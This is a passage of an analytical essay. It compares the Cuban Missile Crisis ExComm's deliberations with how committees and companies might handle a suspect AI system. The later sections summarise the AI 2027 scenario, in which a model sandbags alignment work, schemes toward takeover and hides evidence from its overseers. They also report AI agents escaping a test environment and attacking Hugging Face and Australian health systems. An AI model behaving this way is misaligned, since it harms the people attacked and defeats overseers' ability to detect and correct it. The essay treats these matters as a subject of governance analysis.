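In a 1989 reanalysis reported by Esser, the psychologist Clark McCauley argued that the group showed groupthink in quickly agreeing on a tough, military response, but then considered carefully what form that response should take. Bernstein similarly finds it hard to explain why Kennedy and his advisers so easily rejected trying secret diplomacy before a quarantine. "Groupthink" may be too harsh a word, since on 18 October the members discussed Bohlen's proposal for a private letter and found real problems with it, although no drafting group worked on the proposal.

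McCauley also counted how many of eight conditions that might produce groupthink were present in each case. The careful choice of a blockade had five, while the failure to prepare for Pearl Harbor, one of Janis's original fiascos, had only three. Judged by the count alone, the blockade decision would have seemed more prone to groupthink. McCauley concluded that three conditions mattered most: isolation from outsiders, a leader who promotes his own solution, and members who are too alike.

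### The study of nineteen crises

In *Decision Making during International Crises*, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) looked for a general pattern across 19 crises since the Second World War. They scored the president's decision-making in each crisis for seven defects, and outside experts rated how the crisis had affected American interests and international conflict. Decisions with more defects tended to have worse outcomes on both measures.

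It is not obvious how the ExComm should score. The table sets out evidence on each defect, mostly from the tapes and minutes.

| Defect | Evidence that the ExComm avoided it | Evidence that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete survey of options | Members discussed everything from acceptance to invasion | Secret diplomacy got little detailed work |
| Incomplete survey of aims | They weighed Berlin, the allies and the chance of nuclear war | They never agreed what the blockade was for |
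| Failure to examine the risks of the preferred option | McNamara listed the blockade's disadvantages first | They said little about accidents |
| Poor search for information | Kennedy questioned General Sweeney about the air strike | They did not follow up the photograph of a Luna launcher |
| Biased use of information | Kennedy heard out the Joint Chiefs, who disagreed with him | Bundy apparently reported only half of a telegram from Ankara |
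| Failure to reconsider rejected options | Kennedy went back to the air strike on 21 October | Accepting the missiles dropped out after 18 October |
| Lack of contingency plans | The Pentagon had plans for a strike and an invasion | Members had no agreed next step if Khrushchev kept building |

A coder using mainly the middle column would record almost no defects, while one using the right-hand column could record all seven. The score depends heavily on which sources the coder reads and how serious a lapse must be to count.

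In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, Welch (1989) argued that the study's sources on the missile crisis looked incomplete in light of new evidence, and he questioned its criteria for a good process and its conclusions. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Neither side had access to the full set of recordings, most of which stayed classified until the mid-1990s.

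A mistake about one crisis would not disprove a pattern found across 19. But Welch chose the missile crisis because it was the best documented case in the study. If incomplete sources misled the coders about that case, they may have misled them about others too.

Hindsight can also bias the evidence, because historians usually know how a crisis ended before they describe how the president handled it. They may look harder for blunders after a failure, and a researcher who codes decisions from their books will then find more defects in the crises that went badly. Easy crises could produce the same pattern, because they make it easier both to deliberate well and to get a good result.

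Later research partly answers the second worry. In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) studied 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, using outcome ratings from 21 foreign-policy experts. Stress and lack of time had very little effect on the outcomes, but the group's structure and handling of information were both significantly related to them. *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (2022) covers all the American cases in a large international data set and finds that advisory structure and leaders' traits affected how much violence the United States used, after allowing for the setting of the conflict and the balance of power.

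These studies make it fairly likely that procedure matters on average, and they suggest which parts of it to look at, but they don't show that it decided the missile crisis. An earlier study, *Antecedents of groupthink* (Schafer and Crichlow, 1996), found that faulty decisions were associated with a lack of impartial leadership and methodical procedures, and with closed-mindedness and pressure to conform. They were not associated with a recent failure, which Janis had expected to be a danger, and Kennedy's own recent failure probably helped him.

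### Gibson and the missing end of the story

In *Avoiding catastrophe*, Gibson (2011) asks how the ExComm could choose a blockade when every option looked bad. According to Steyer and Laroche, he selected the five hours that dealt with three decisions from more than twenty hours of recordings, and retranscribed them using the methods of conversation analysis, the close study of how people take turns and respond to each other.

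His starting point is that the members spent much of their time telling stories about the future. At first, the story about a blockade usually went like this:

1. The Navy stops more weapons from reaching Cuba.
2. Khrushchev leaves the missiles that are already there in place.
3. Soviet technicians get some of them ready to fire.
4. The United States bombs the sites.
5. Soviet crews launch some of the missiles at American cities, perhaps without orders.

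Gibson (2012), in *Telling, but Perhaps not Believing*, writes that from 18 October Kennedy repeatedly heard a version of the blockade story without the nuclear ending. The members had not found an answer to the danger. They told the story again and again, each time as if for the first time, and eventually stopped including the bombing of operational missiles.

Gibson calls this suppression and identifies several ways it happened. A speaker could leave the danger out, hold back from mentioning it, or refer to it too vaguely for anyone to take it up. If he did raise it, the others could talk over him or ignore him. Robert Kennedy and Bundy tried to revive the warning, but Gibson finds that they could not speak long enough to make their point.

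McNamara's reply to Robert Kennedy at the end of the 18 October tape, "Then you talk," helps to show what was at stake. Robert Kennedy's question about continued construction had brought the story to its third step. The obvious next question was what the United States would do once the missiles were ready, and Thompson's plan that day had been to bomb them. McNamara replaced this fourth step with a negotiation, so nobody had to imagine the fifth. He didn't explain what would happen if the talks failed. (The president had already left the room, so this exchange can't have influenced him directly.)

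The other two decisions Gibson examines also look less deliberate than admiring accounts suggest. When the group discussed which ships to intercept, they had trouble connecting the blockade with the removal of the missiles, and ships reached the line before they had agreed on a policy. Steyer and Laroche report that Gibson attributes Kennedy's decision to let several ships through to indecision rather than a worked-out plan to avoid escalation. On 27 October the members disagreed about which of Khrushchev's letters to answer. They kept telling two incompatible stories about how he would react and seldom confronted the difference.

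Gibson's picture of the group is much less flattering than Janis's, but he also thinks the results were good. He suggests that in the most trying times a group may need to behave in ways that would normally look like muddled thinking. If every option seems to end in catastrophe, complete honesty about each one might leave a leader unable to act.

The political scientist Frank Harvey objects that Gibson's findings do not overturn the standard accounts of the crisis. He seems to be right about the main choice. The usual explanation is that Kennedy could start with a blockade and bomb later, but could not do the reverse. Gibson helps to explain why the blockade became acceptable, but Kennedy could still have preferred it for the usual reason.

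There are other reasons for caution. Kennedy made his decision on 20 October at a meeting that nobody taped, so close analysis of the talk can't cover the most important session. The minutes show that Taylor and Kennedy were still discussing the risks of waiting. By then, analysts thought that two missile sites were operational, so an immediate air strike would have carried some of the same danger as a later one. This gave members a reasonable basis to stop treating that danger as an objection specific to the blockade.

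Gibson himself says that after announcing the blockade, Kennedy told anyone who would listen that he was worried about the danger, so Kennedy cannot have forgotten it. Gibson told Penn, his university, that the fate of the world depended partly on the accidents of group talk. He was assuming that the talk shaped how Kennedy saw his options. It probably did to some extent, but Kennedy also talked to people outside the meetings and had time to think alone.

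Suppression alone also can't explain why the outcome was good. A group can stop discussing the risks of a reckless option as easily as those of a prudent one. If the members had stopped mentioning that an air strike would leave some missiles intact, the same habits of conversation could have led them to bomb Cuba. Gibson's work is strong evidence against the idea that the ExComm weighed every risk and picked the smallest, but explaining why it settled on the safer course still requires looking at the arguments it did hear.

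### Would a vote have gone differently?

Much of the case for crediting Kennedy comes from 27 October, when he privately offered a trade that most of his advisers had opposed for much of the day. He followed his advisers in public by answering Khrushchev's first letter, while dealing privately with the demand in the second. Gibson calls this "decision-making by division".

The members never voted formally, so any count is a guess. This one assumes they would have voted for what they were recommending at the time.

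| Date | Question | Likely majority | What Kennedy did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October | How to respond to the missiles | Some form of air strike | Put off the decision |
| 19 October | Air strike or blockade | Uncertain, and changing during the day | Left the advisers to argue |
| 20 October | Air strike or blockade | Blockade | Chose the blockade |
| 27 October, morning | Accept the public trade | No | Kept arguing for it |
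| 27 October, evening | Answer the first letter | Yes | Answered it, with a private promise |

The timing of a vote on the blockade would have mattered more than whether members had a vote at all. A majority vote on the first day might well have started a war, while one on 20 October would have agreed with Kennedy. This supports Janis's explanation as much as the one that credits Kennedy, because the members had moved away from the air strike during four days of argument. Kennedy had changed his position too, since he was still considering an early air strike on 18 October.

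If the ExComm had decided by vote on 27 October, it would probably have sent Khrushchev the same public letter but not the private promise. Johnson, Ball and McCone had all moved towards a trade by late afternoon, so a majority for one was at least possible. But someone would have had to propose it openly to the committee, and Kennedy's inner group expected some members to call it a betrayal. A larger group could also have leaked the promise.

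Khrushchev might have settled for the pledge not to invade Cuba, even without the promise to remove the Jupiters. If he had refused, the danger would have been greater, because a committee that had voted against the trade would have had to reverse itself under pressure, tighten the blockade or attack. Kennedy had already shown that he would give up the Jupiters, and if Rusk's story is true, he had also prepared a way to do it in public.

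Even that day, the outcome did not depend on Kennedy's judgement alone, because Thompson had to persuade him to try replying to Khrushchev's first letter, which supplied the public terms of the settlement.

Kennedy's advisers were free to disagree with him, but the ExComm's rules did not require him to listen. The arrangement that let him overrule cautious objections to a trade would also have let a more aggressive president overrule objections to an air strike. In the laboratory studies that Esser reviewed, groups with directive leaders generally considered fewer facts and fewer solutions. When a leader named his favourite solution early, the others tended to accept it.

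### Luck, and the man in Moscow

In *Esquire* in 1969, Dean Acheson, who had recommended bombing the missile sites, attributed Kennedy's success to "plain dumb luck". He had a motive to say so, because his own advice would look bad if the blockade had worked through good judgement. But his view is worth taking seriously, since the blockade could not remove any missiles and succeeded only because Khrushchev gave way.

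The good outcome was only partly luck. Kennedy could not control Khrushchev's caution, but he gave him time and several chances to retreat without humiliation. Khrushchev would have found it much harder to stay cautious if an air strike had killed thousands of his soldiers.

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas also argues from luck, but in a different way and with evidence that Acheson didn't have. He stresses how much depended on events that neither leader controlled, the best-known example being the one involving the captain of the submarine B-59. He warns that treating the crisis as a triumph of management makes people too confident that leaders can manage the next one. Bernstein adds that the American planes sent up to help the U-2 that strayed over Siberia carried nuclear weapons. He points out that neither Kennedy nor any of his top associates was in control during any of the dangerous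 American incidents. McNamara eventually decided that such crises cannot be managed and that governments have to avoid them.

This kind of luck is compatible with good decisions. Other people determined how each incident turned out, but Kennedy had some influence over how many submarine captains were frightened and for how long. He raised the risk by choosing a public confrontation at sea and lowered it by putting off retaliation for the lost U-2.

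Khrushchev's decisions probably mattered as much as anything the ExComm did, since even the best-run committee could not have ended the crisis peacefully without his cooperation. He had also done much to cause the crisis by secretly sending missiles to Cuba.

American policy had also helped to cause the crisis, so any credit for ending it goes to people who were partly responsible for it. Besides threatening Cuba, the United States was far ahead in long-range missiles and still building more. Bernstein gives the United States about 177 intercontinental missiles in October 1962. The American estimate for the Soviet Union was 75, and later Soviet information put the real number at only 20 to 44. The ExComm gave little thought to how this looked from Moscow. On 16 October Kennedy compared the missiles in Cuba to the United States putting missiles in Turkey, apparently forgetting that it had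 done so. When someone reminded him, he seemed to lose interest in the comparison.

### What a single case can show about cause

Most of these explanations are compatible. The members argued freely enough to move away from an air strike, as Janis thought, and may have done so partly by no longer mentioning a danger they could not remove, as Gibson thinks. Kennedy then went further than most of them would have gone openly, and both he and Khrushchev were lucky with events they did not control. But the ExComm can't have examined every option thoroughly if it kept one of the worst dangers out of its discussions, and the recordings support Gibson's view that it did keep that danger out.

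How much credit the deliberation deserves is a separate question, and some invented numbers show what an answer would need. Suppose that a blockade had an 80 per cent chance of ending in peace and an immediate air strike only 40 per cent. Suppose also that whenever a strike would have ended peacefully, a blockade would have done so too. Then among all the blockades that end in peace, half would have ended in peace even after a strike. Given that peace followed, the chance that choosing the blockade made the difference is:

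(0.8 − 0.4) / 0.8 = 0.5, or 50 per cent.

The deliberation deserves credit only if it changed Kennedy's choice. If there was a 70 per cent chance that he would otherwise have ordered a strike, the chance that deliberation prevented a war is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 per cent. The answer is very sensitive to how dangerous a strike would have been:

| Chance of peace after an air strike | Chance that the deliberation prevented a war |
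|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 40% | 35% |
| 70% | 9% |

Historians can be fairly confident that the deliberation helped Kennedy choose the blockade, but much less confident that it prevented a nuclear war. The tapes of 16 October make it reasonable to think that the following days of deliberation changed the decision. But nobody can observe what would have followed a strike. The Soviet nuclear weapons in Cuba make a peaceful ending look less likely, while the Soviet leadership's decision on 22 October not to let the crisis lead to war makes it look more likely.

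## Which committees would decide in an AI emergency, and what have they decided so far?

An AI branch point is a decision that could greatly change how powerful AI develops. One example is whether to keep using a system that may be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned system can still be very good at its work, so the people deciding may have only indirect signs that anything is wrong.

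In the United States, the companies that build the most capable AI systems mostly make decisions in an AI emergency themselves, and the best-known committee with the power to overrule such a company is fictional.

### The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which an American company, OpenBrain, uses AI systems to do most of its AI research. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of its newest system, Agent-4, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a person. The company makes a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

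OpenBrain uses an older system, Agent-3, to monitor Agent-4, and the monitoring turns up two warning signs. First, when Agent-3 adds random "noise" to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some tasks in alignment research, the work of making AI systems follow their developers' intentions. Noise would normally make a system worse, so Agent-4 may have been doing this work badly on purpose. Second, the company's probes, which look inside a system for signs of what it is thinking about, keep detecting thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated tasks.

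OpenBrain's researchers have also deliberately built misaligned models as test cases, and their methods could not reliably detect or remove scheming. Agent-4 could therefore be misaligned without anyone noticing, though the tests do not show that it is. Less worried colleagues answer that the probes often give false alarms, and that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm in secure data centres with Agent-3 watching it.

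An invented calculation shows how both groups could be reasoning sensibly. Suppose a researcher starts out 20 per cent confident that Agent-4 is misaligned. She thinks the probes would raise an alarm 95 per cent of the time if it were misaligned and 50 per cent of the time if it were not. After an alarm, Bayes' rule gives:

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.19 / 0.59, or about 32 per cent.

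If the noise result is equally informative and independent of the probes, her confidence rises to about 47 per cent. A colleague who started at 2 per cent would reach only about 7 per cent on the same evidence. Even 7 per cent might justify stopping, given what a takeover would mean, but he would have to weigh that risk against the chance of losing the lead to DeepCent.

OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3 until the team understands what is happening. The company's leaders are interested but hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial. Then a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House, already nervous about OpenBrain's power, expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee.

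The committee is a joint management body of company leaders and several government employees. Its members cast ten votes, but Kokotajlo and colleagues do not name them or say how many come from each side. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but drops the idea after employees protest, so he takes part in the debate over his own company's system. Pretending to be neutral, he proposes extra safety training and better monitoring for Agent-4, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

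In the story, a small group of government officials starts planning in August for an AI that escapes human control, and they agree with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. Someone would still have to decide when to use it. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it defined deployment as release outside the company, so the British government learns nothing about a system that OpenBrain uses only internally.

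### Two votes on the same evidence

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings that branch at the committee's decision. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 inside the company in one ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the other, so at least two members must vote differently. They vote to slow down because of public pressure and their own fear of misalignment, not because of new evidence about Agent-4.

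After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs disappear although the problem remains. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims. Agent-5 makes sure that the committee sees no evidence that would make it stop. The members give it more autonomy, partly because they decided months ago that things were probably fine and nothing bad has happened since. China offers large concessions for a pause, but the president refuses because America is winning. The ending runs to mid-2030, when a later system that the American and Chinese AIs designed together kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

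After the vote to slow down, the committee does not shut Agent-4 down immediately. OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, which forces them to communicate in written English, and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The researchers isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from different weeks, ask each one the same questions about its research, and get contradictory answers. They conclude that Agent-4 had been hiding discoveries about how AI systems work internally so that it could use them to make its successor serve its own aims. This persuades the company's leaders to shut Agent-4 down.

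So the committee gets the decisive evidence only after it has slowed down. Isolating the copies also makes it harder for them to agree on a false account. In the other ending, the committee could in principle reconsider at any time, but an AI system increasingly controls what its members learn.

Slowing down lets DeepCent catch up, because the safer model that replaces Agent-4 speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the president uses emergency powers to close the AI projects of the five companies trailing it and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent.

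The committee then grows to between ten and twenty members, half from technology companies and half from government, including the president. The full committee must now approve any change to the document that sets the AI systems' goals. Every member can also read the records of everyone's conversations with the AI systems, which makes it harder for one member to use the systems to plot against the others.

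This doesn't remove the danger of so few people controlling so much. In an Effective Altruism Forum post introducing the team's later work, Rodriguez and Cox summarise the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. In a note, *AI 2027* compares the committee in the slowdown ending to C. S. Lewis's "Conditioners", people who shape all later generations as they please.

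*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it is a story, and the votes in it are not evidence of how a real committee would behave. When they published it, Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to match humans in every area, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They also say the scenario is much less certain after 2026.

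AI 2027 assumes that Agent-4 is misaligned, so the cautious vote in the story cannot be a false alarm. A real committee might lose its lead by slowing down over a harmless system.

The story also assumes that one American company has a large enough lead for its oversight committee to matter. By early 2026 several companies seemed to be competing for the lead. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind. A committee that could stop only OpenBrain would have much less control over what happened next.

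Kokotajlo and colleagues think slowing down is better than racing, but they do not recommend the rest of the slowdown ending. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, they propose a verified agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040.

### Who decides inside the companies

The companies' published safety rules give the decision to a few executives, with varying oversight from the board. OpenAI's rules for catastrophic risks are in its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards for a model, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice. A safety committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

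Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision and report it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework requires a company governance body to accept the safety case for a dangerous model before its general release, but does not specify which body. The companies revise these documents often.

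None of these arrangements includes a government official. They also depend on the quality of the evidence that reaches the executives, so the dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models, matters. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale. On 18 August, OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team.

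The two accounts may partly describe the same reorganisation in different words. It matters more whether one group still has the job of putting together the whole case that a model is too dangerous, because several teams could each find a worrying sign that looks minor by itself, as the signs about Agent-4 would have.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI could not have held an emergency meeting about the attack for about a week afterwards, because it did not know its agents were involved.

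Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that on 18 August OpenAI announced new security measures and said it had paused training for two weeks. The pause covered only reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The announcement came 29 days after OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers, but the pause had already happened by then, so the gap doesn't show how long OpenAI took to decide.

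OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company was concerned by the attack its agents had carried out and by preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI therefore had much plainer evidence than the fictional committee, because another company had been attacked and it did not have to infer bad behaviour from probes. That made a pause easier to justify, but the warning came after the harm. In the statement, OpenAI acknowledges that developing and testing models internally carries its own risks, and promises better monitoring at every stage of training. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not have prevented the July attack.

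OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level and said it would restrict the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. It began releasing the model two days later, 16 days after announcing the pause.

The release did not settle the argument inside the company. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), published on 9 September, describes an "existential debate" at OpenAI about how far and how fast it could safely go. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a blog post that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep growing at full speed for much longer. The worried researchers in *AI 2027* tell the committee roughly the same thing, but Pachocki said it publicly and about the whole industry. Because "much longer" is vague, people who accept his view could still disagree about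 when to stop.

### Later decisions, and what outsiders can see of them

OpenAI paused training again in September and shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Later in the autumn it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi's AI newsletter, *AI #195*. Zvi also mentions OpenAI's new "somewhat embedded evaluators", outsiders who assess models from within the company. Anthropic, whose agents had also broken into other companies' systems, halted its external cyber evaluations.

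OpenAI did decide against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, an expensive choice for a company with close competitors. But it released a successor, GPT-6.2, within weeks, which shows that a company can shelve one model without slowing its development much. To judge whether the delay was long enough, an outsider would need to know what OpenAI had found wrong with GPT-6.1 and how it established that GPT-6.2 was better.

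The companies have not published minutes of the discussions behind these decisions. The public can see what they announced and the reasons they gave, but not which alternatives they rejected, who objected, or whether executives followed their safety advisers. When OpenAI says it paused, outsiders can't tell whether its leaders chose the most cautious option they considered or the least cautious one their staff would accept. Embedded evaluators may help, depending on how much of the internal argument they are allowed to see and report.

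### The White House accord

Executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* lists them as Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The accord calls for risk assessments, internal checks and outside reviews of what the companies' models can do and how they behave.

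According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as their designers intended, which is close to asking whether the systems are misaligned. The companies also promised to try to keep their tools from hacking into technical systems "in unintended ways", as had happened at Hugging Face.

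The accord is voluntary and seems to have no legal force. An auditor could warn that a model is dangerous, but the company would still decide whether to keep using it. Some industry leaders had asked for federal regulation, but Trump ruled it out. He has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", so the companies have little reason to expect him to punish them for ignoring an audit.

### The Super Intelligence Force

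Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Clayton was new to intelligence. His Senate confirmation hearing was only in July, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), and he had earlier chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator.

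Press accounts disagree about the other members. El Cronista and Hindustan Times list three: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. If Carter is right, at least one member of the Force knows the fictional version, since Rodriguez and Cox say Vance has read *AI 2027*.

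Trump told the Force to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and to handle the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. He did not say in his announcement what authority it would have. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that it would look at existing law and at what Congress might do. He pointed to finance, where regulators developed risk models with the industry. That may be a good way to write rules over several years, but it offers little guidance for a decision needed within days.

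The Force soon became more demanding. Stan (2026) reported on 16 October, in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, that the Force had started work and had told the companies to report incidents, warning them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". If the 120 days began around then, they end in mid-February 2027.

Reporting would fix a weakness, since officials cannot respond to an incident they haven't heard about. But the July attack shows that a duty to report has limits, because OpenAI could not have reported its agents' behaviour before discovering it. A company that sees only ambiguous warning signs, like those in *AI 2027*, could also honestly conclude that it has no incident to report.

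The Justice Department announced a separate task force on 5 November, based on a memorandum dated 13 October, and made it the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the group organises criminal and civil cases that involve AI, recommends enforcement priorities and advises on legislation. The memorandum mainly concerns misuse by foreign states, criminals and companies that break the law. These prosecutors might make a company pay for a disaster afterwards, which could encourage caution, but their job is not to decide whether the company should switch a model off.

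The table sets out what each body could do about a company that wanted to keep using a suspect model.

| Body | Who sits on it | Power over the model |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight Committee (fictional) | Company leaders and government employees | Can order the company to slow down or stop |
| Company leadership | Executives, with advice from safety staff | Decides, subject to the board |
| Auditors under the accord | Independent experts | Can assess and warn |
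| Super Intelligence Force | Clayton and other senior officials | None announced; demands reports of incidents |
| Justice Department task force | Prosecutors and other department officials | Can help bring cases if someone breaks the law |

In a real emergency, the president would probably take charge himself, whatever formal powers these bodies have. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that this moment would feel more like the Cuban Missile Crisis than like negotiating a treaty. Since the Force reports directly to Trump, it could easily become the group he turns to. Its members, who have been told to keep America in the lead, would then be advising him on whether to stop a leading American model.

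### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. If an AI system from one country attacked targets in the other, the government responsible could use the channel to explain quickly that it had not ordered the attack, but it would first have to know that the system was its own.

A channel for messages is much less than an agreement to slow down. In *AI 2027* the fear of falling behind DeepCent is the main argument for continuing to use Agent-4, and a message from Beijing promising restraint would not answer it unless Washington could check that the promise was being kept. Kokotajlo and colleagues discuss several ways of checking:

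- Each country could use spies, satellites and hacking to look for large training runs, though the other might hide them.
- Both could switch off their AI chips and let inspectors confirm it. This is the easiest method to verify, but it is extremely costly.
- They could fit chips with tamper-resistant devices that report what the chips are doing, so that some work could continue.
- They could question officials with AI lie detectors, if anyone manages to build reliable ones and politicians agree to face them.

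Even in the slowdown ending, the two governments fail to agree in December 2027, after working on verification technology. Neither wants to be seen giving in, and neither is convinced that the technology would catch the other cheating.

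## Which lessons of the ExComm carry over to an AI committee, and which do not?

Siobhan Kennedy (2026) writes in *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, for Channel 4 News, that many people are drawing parallels between the crisis and the race to build advanced AI. Her article appeared days after Australia disclosed that OpenAI's agents had got into its healthcare system and come close to private medical records. OpenAI discovered the June incident only in August and told the Australians in September. In October the *New York Times* writer Amanda Taub also compared 1962 with the AI race, in a column that *Amar Ujala* published in Hindi as *एआई या तबाही* (2026). The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, wants AI to have the kind of strategic doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War.

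Most research on the analogy concerns nuclear weapons in general. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history and sorted them into four subjects: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. None of these is about how a small group decides in an emergency. Critics object that nuclear weapons are one narrow kind of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy, is hard to detect and comes largely from companies. Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful even where the two differ. It can supply concepts for describing a rivalry, show why a policy would fail for AI, or make an ambitious proposal seem worth discussing.

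A *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026, which Minval carries in Russian translation, treats nuclear history as an inspiration but not a template. It raises the same points about companies and detection, and adds that the nuclear record is less reassuring than it looks, because Washington and Moscow were one or two decisions away from nuclear war in October 1962. Digi24's Romanian summary of the essay takes its title, *Norocul se poate epuiza* ("Luck can run out"), from this argument. *Today's AI Threat*, an older critique from CISAC, Stanford's security centre, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

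These writers disagree mostly about treaties, inspectors and arms races. This section covers the narrower question of how a committee should handle a suspect AI system. The answers below are inferences from the record of 1962, not findings from research on AI committees.

### A first step that can be undone

Kennedy could start with a blockade and still bomb later, because the blockade did little that he couldn't undo. The exceptions were that he lost the advantage of surprise and that Soviet crews made more missiles ready in the meantime.

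The condition holds fairly well for AI. A company that takes a suspect model out of use still has its weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and can restore it the next day. It can't take back weights it has published. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes two experts who say that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. Internal use can also be hard to undo, for example once the model has helped train its successor.

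Isolating a model may be a better first step than the blockade was. Work on the missiles in Cuba continued during the blockade, but a model that isn't running can't do anything.

Supporters of continued use could reply that their option is the reversible one, because the committee can stop later. The committee in *AI 2027* keeps the right to stop but never uses it, because by then the AI system influences what the members hear. A committee should therefore ask whether it would still find out about a problem after another month of use.

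A company that stops loses time against its rivals and can't get it back. This loss resembles the loss of surprise in 1962, and how much it matters depends on how close the rivals are.

### Time to think

Kennedy had six days to think because Khrushchev didn't know that the Americans had found the missiles, and because the missiles did nothing in the meantime. A committee responding to a dangerous AI cannot safely assume that the AI is unaware of being discovered or that it will do nothing while the committee deliberates.

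Kennedy saw the photographs two days after the U-2 took them, but OpenAI did not discover the Australian intrusion for about two months. A company may be the last to learn what its own system has done, and the victims may already be asking questions by then.

A running AI system also uses the time a committee spends deliberating. Agent-4 runs at fifty times human speed, so six days of deliberation would give each copy the equivalent of 300 days. In terms of the earlier waiting calculation, the daily risk could be highest at the start, while the suspect system is still working. An AI committee would therefore have to restrict the system before deliberating, unlike Kennedy, who deliberated before he acted.

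It is less clear whether an AI committee should copy the ExComm's secrecy. Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, writes that once everyone begins talking about an issue, the probability of a rational decision usually falls to zero. He is exaggerating, but the ExComm's experience partly supports his point, since Kennedy's advisers changed their minds during a week when nobody outside was demanding a response. Researchers whose studies appear in Hatz's review are more doubtful. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and argues that rivals would stay close behind even a laboratory with that level of security. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's deliberation and the trust it needs to cooperate with others.

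Keeping an AI accident private for a few days to establish the facts seems defensible. But this could mean hiding the accident from the people it harmed, a problem Kennedy did not face when he kept the discovery of the missiles secret for a week.

American policy already includes some delay. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking some AI companies to let the government review powerful new models 30 days before public release, according to the editors' introduction to Ferguson's article. The review gives officials time to think about a release, but a model can cause trouble inside the company long before then.

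### Rival groups

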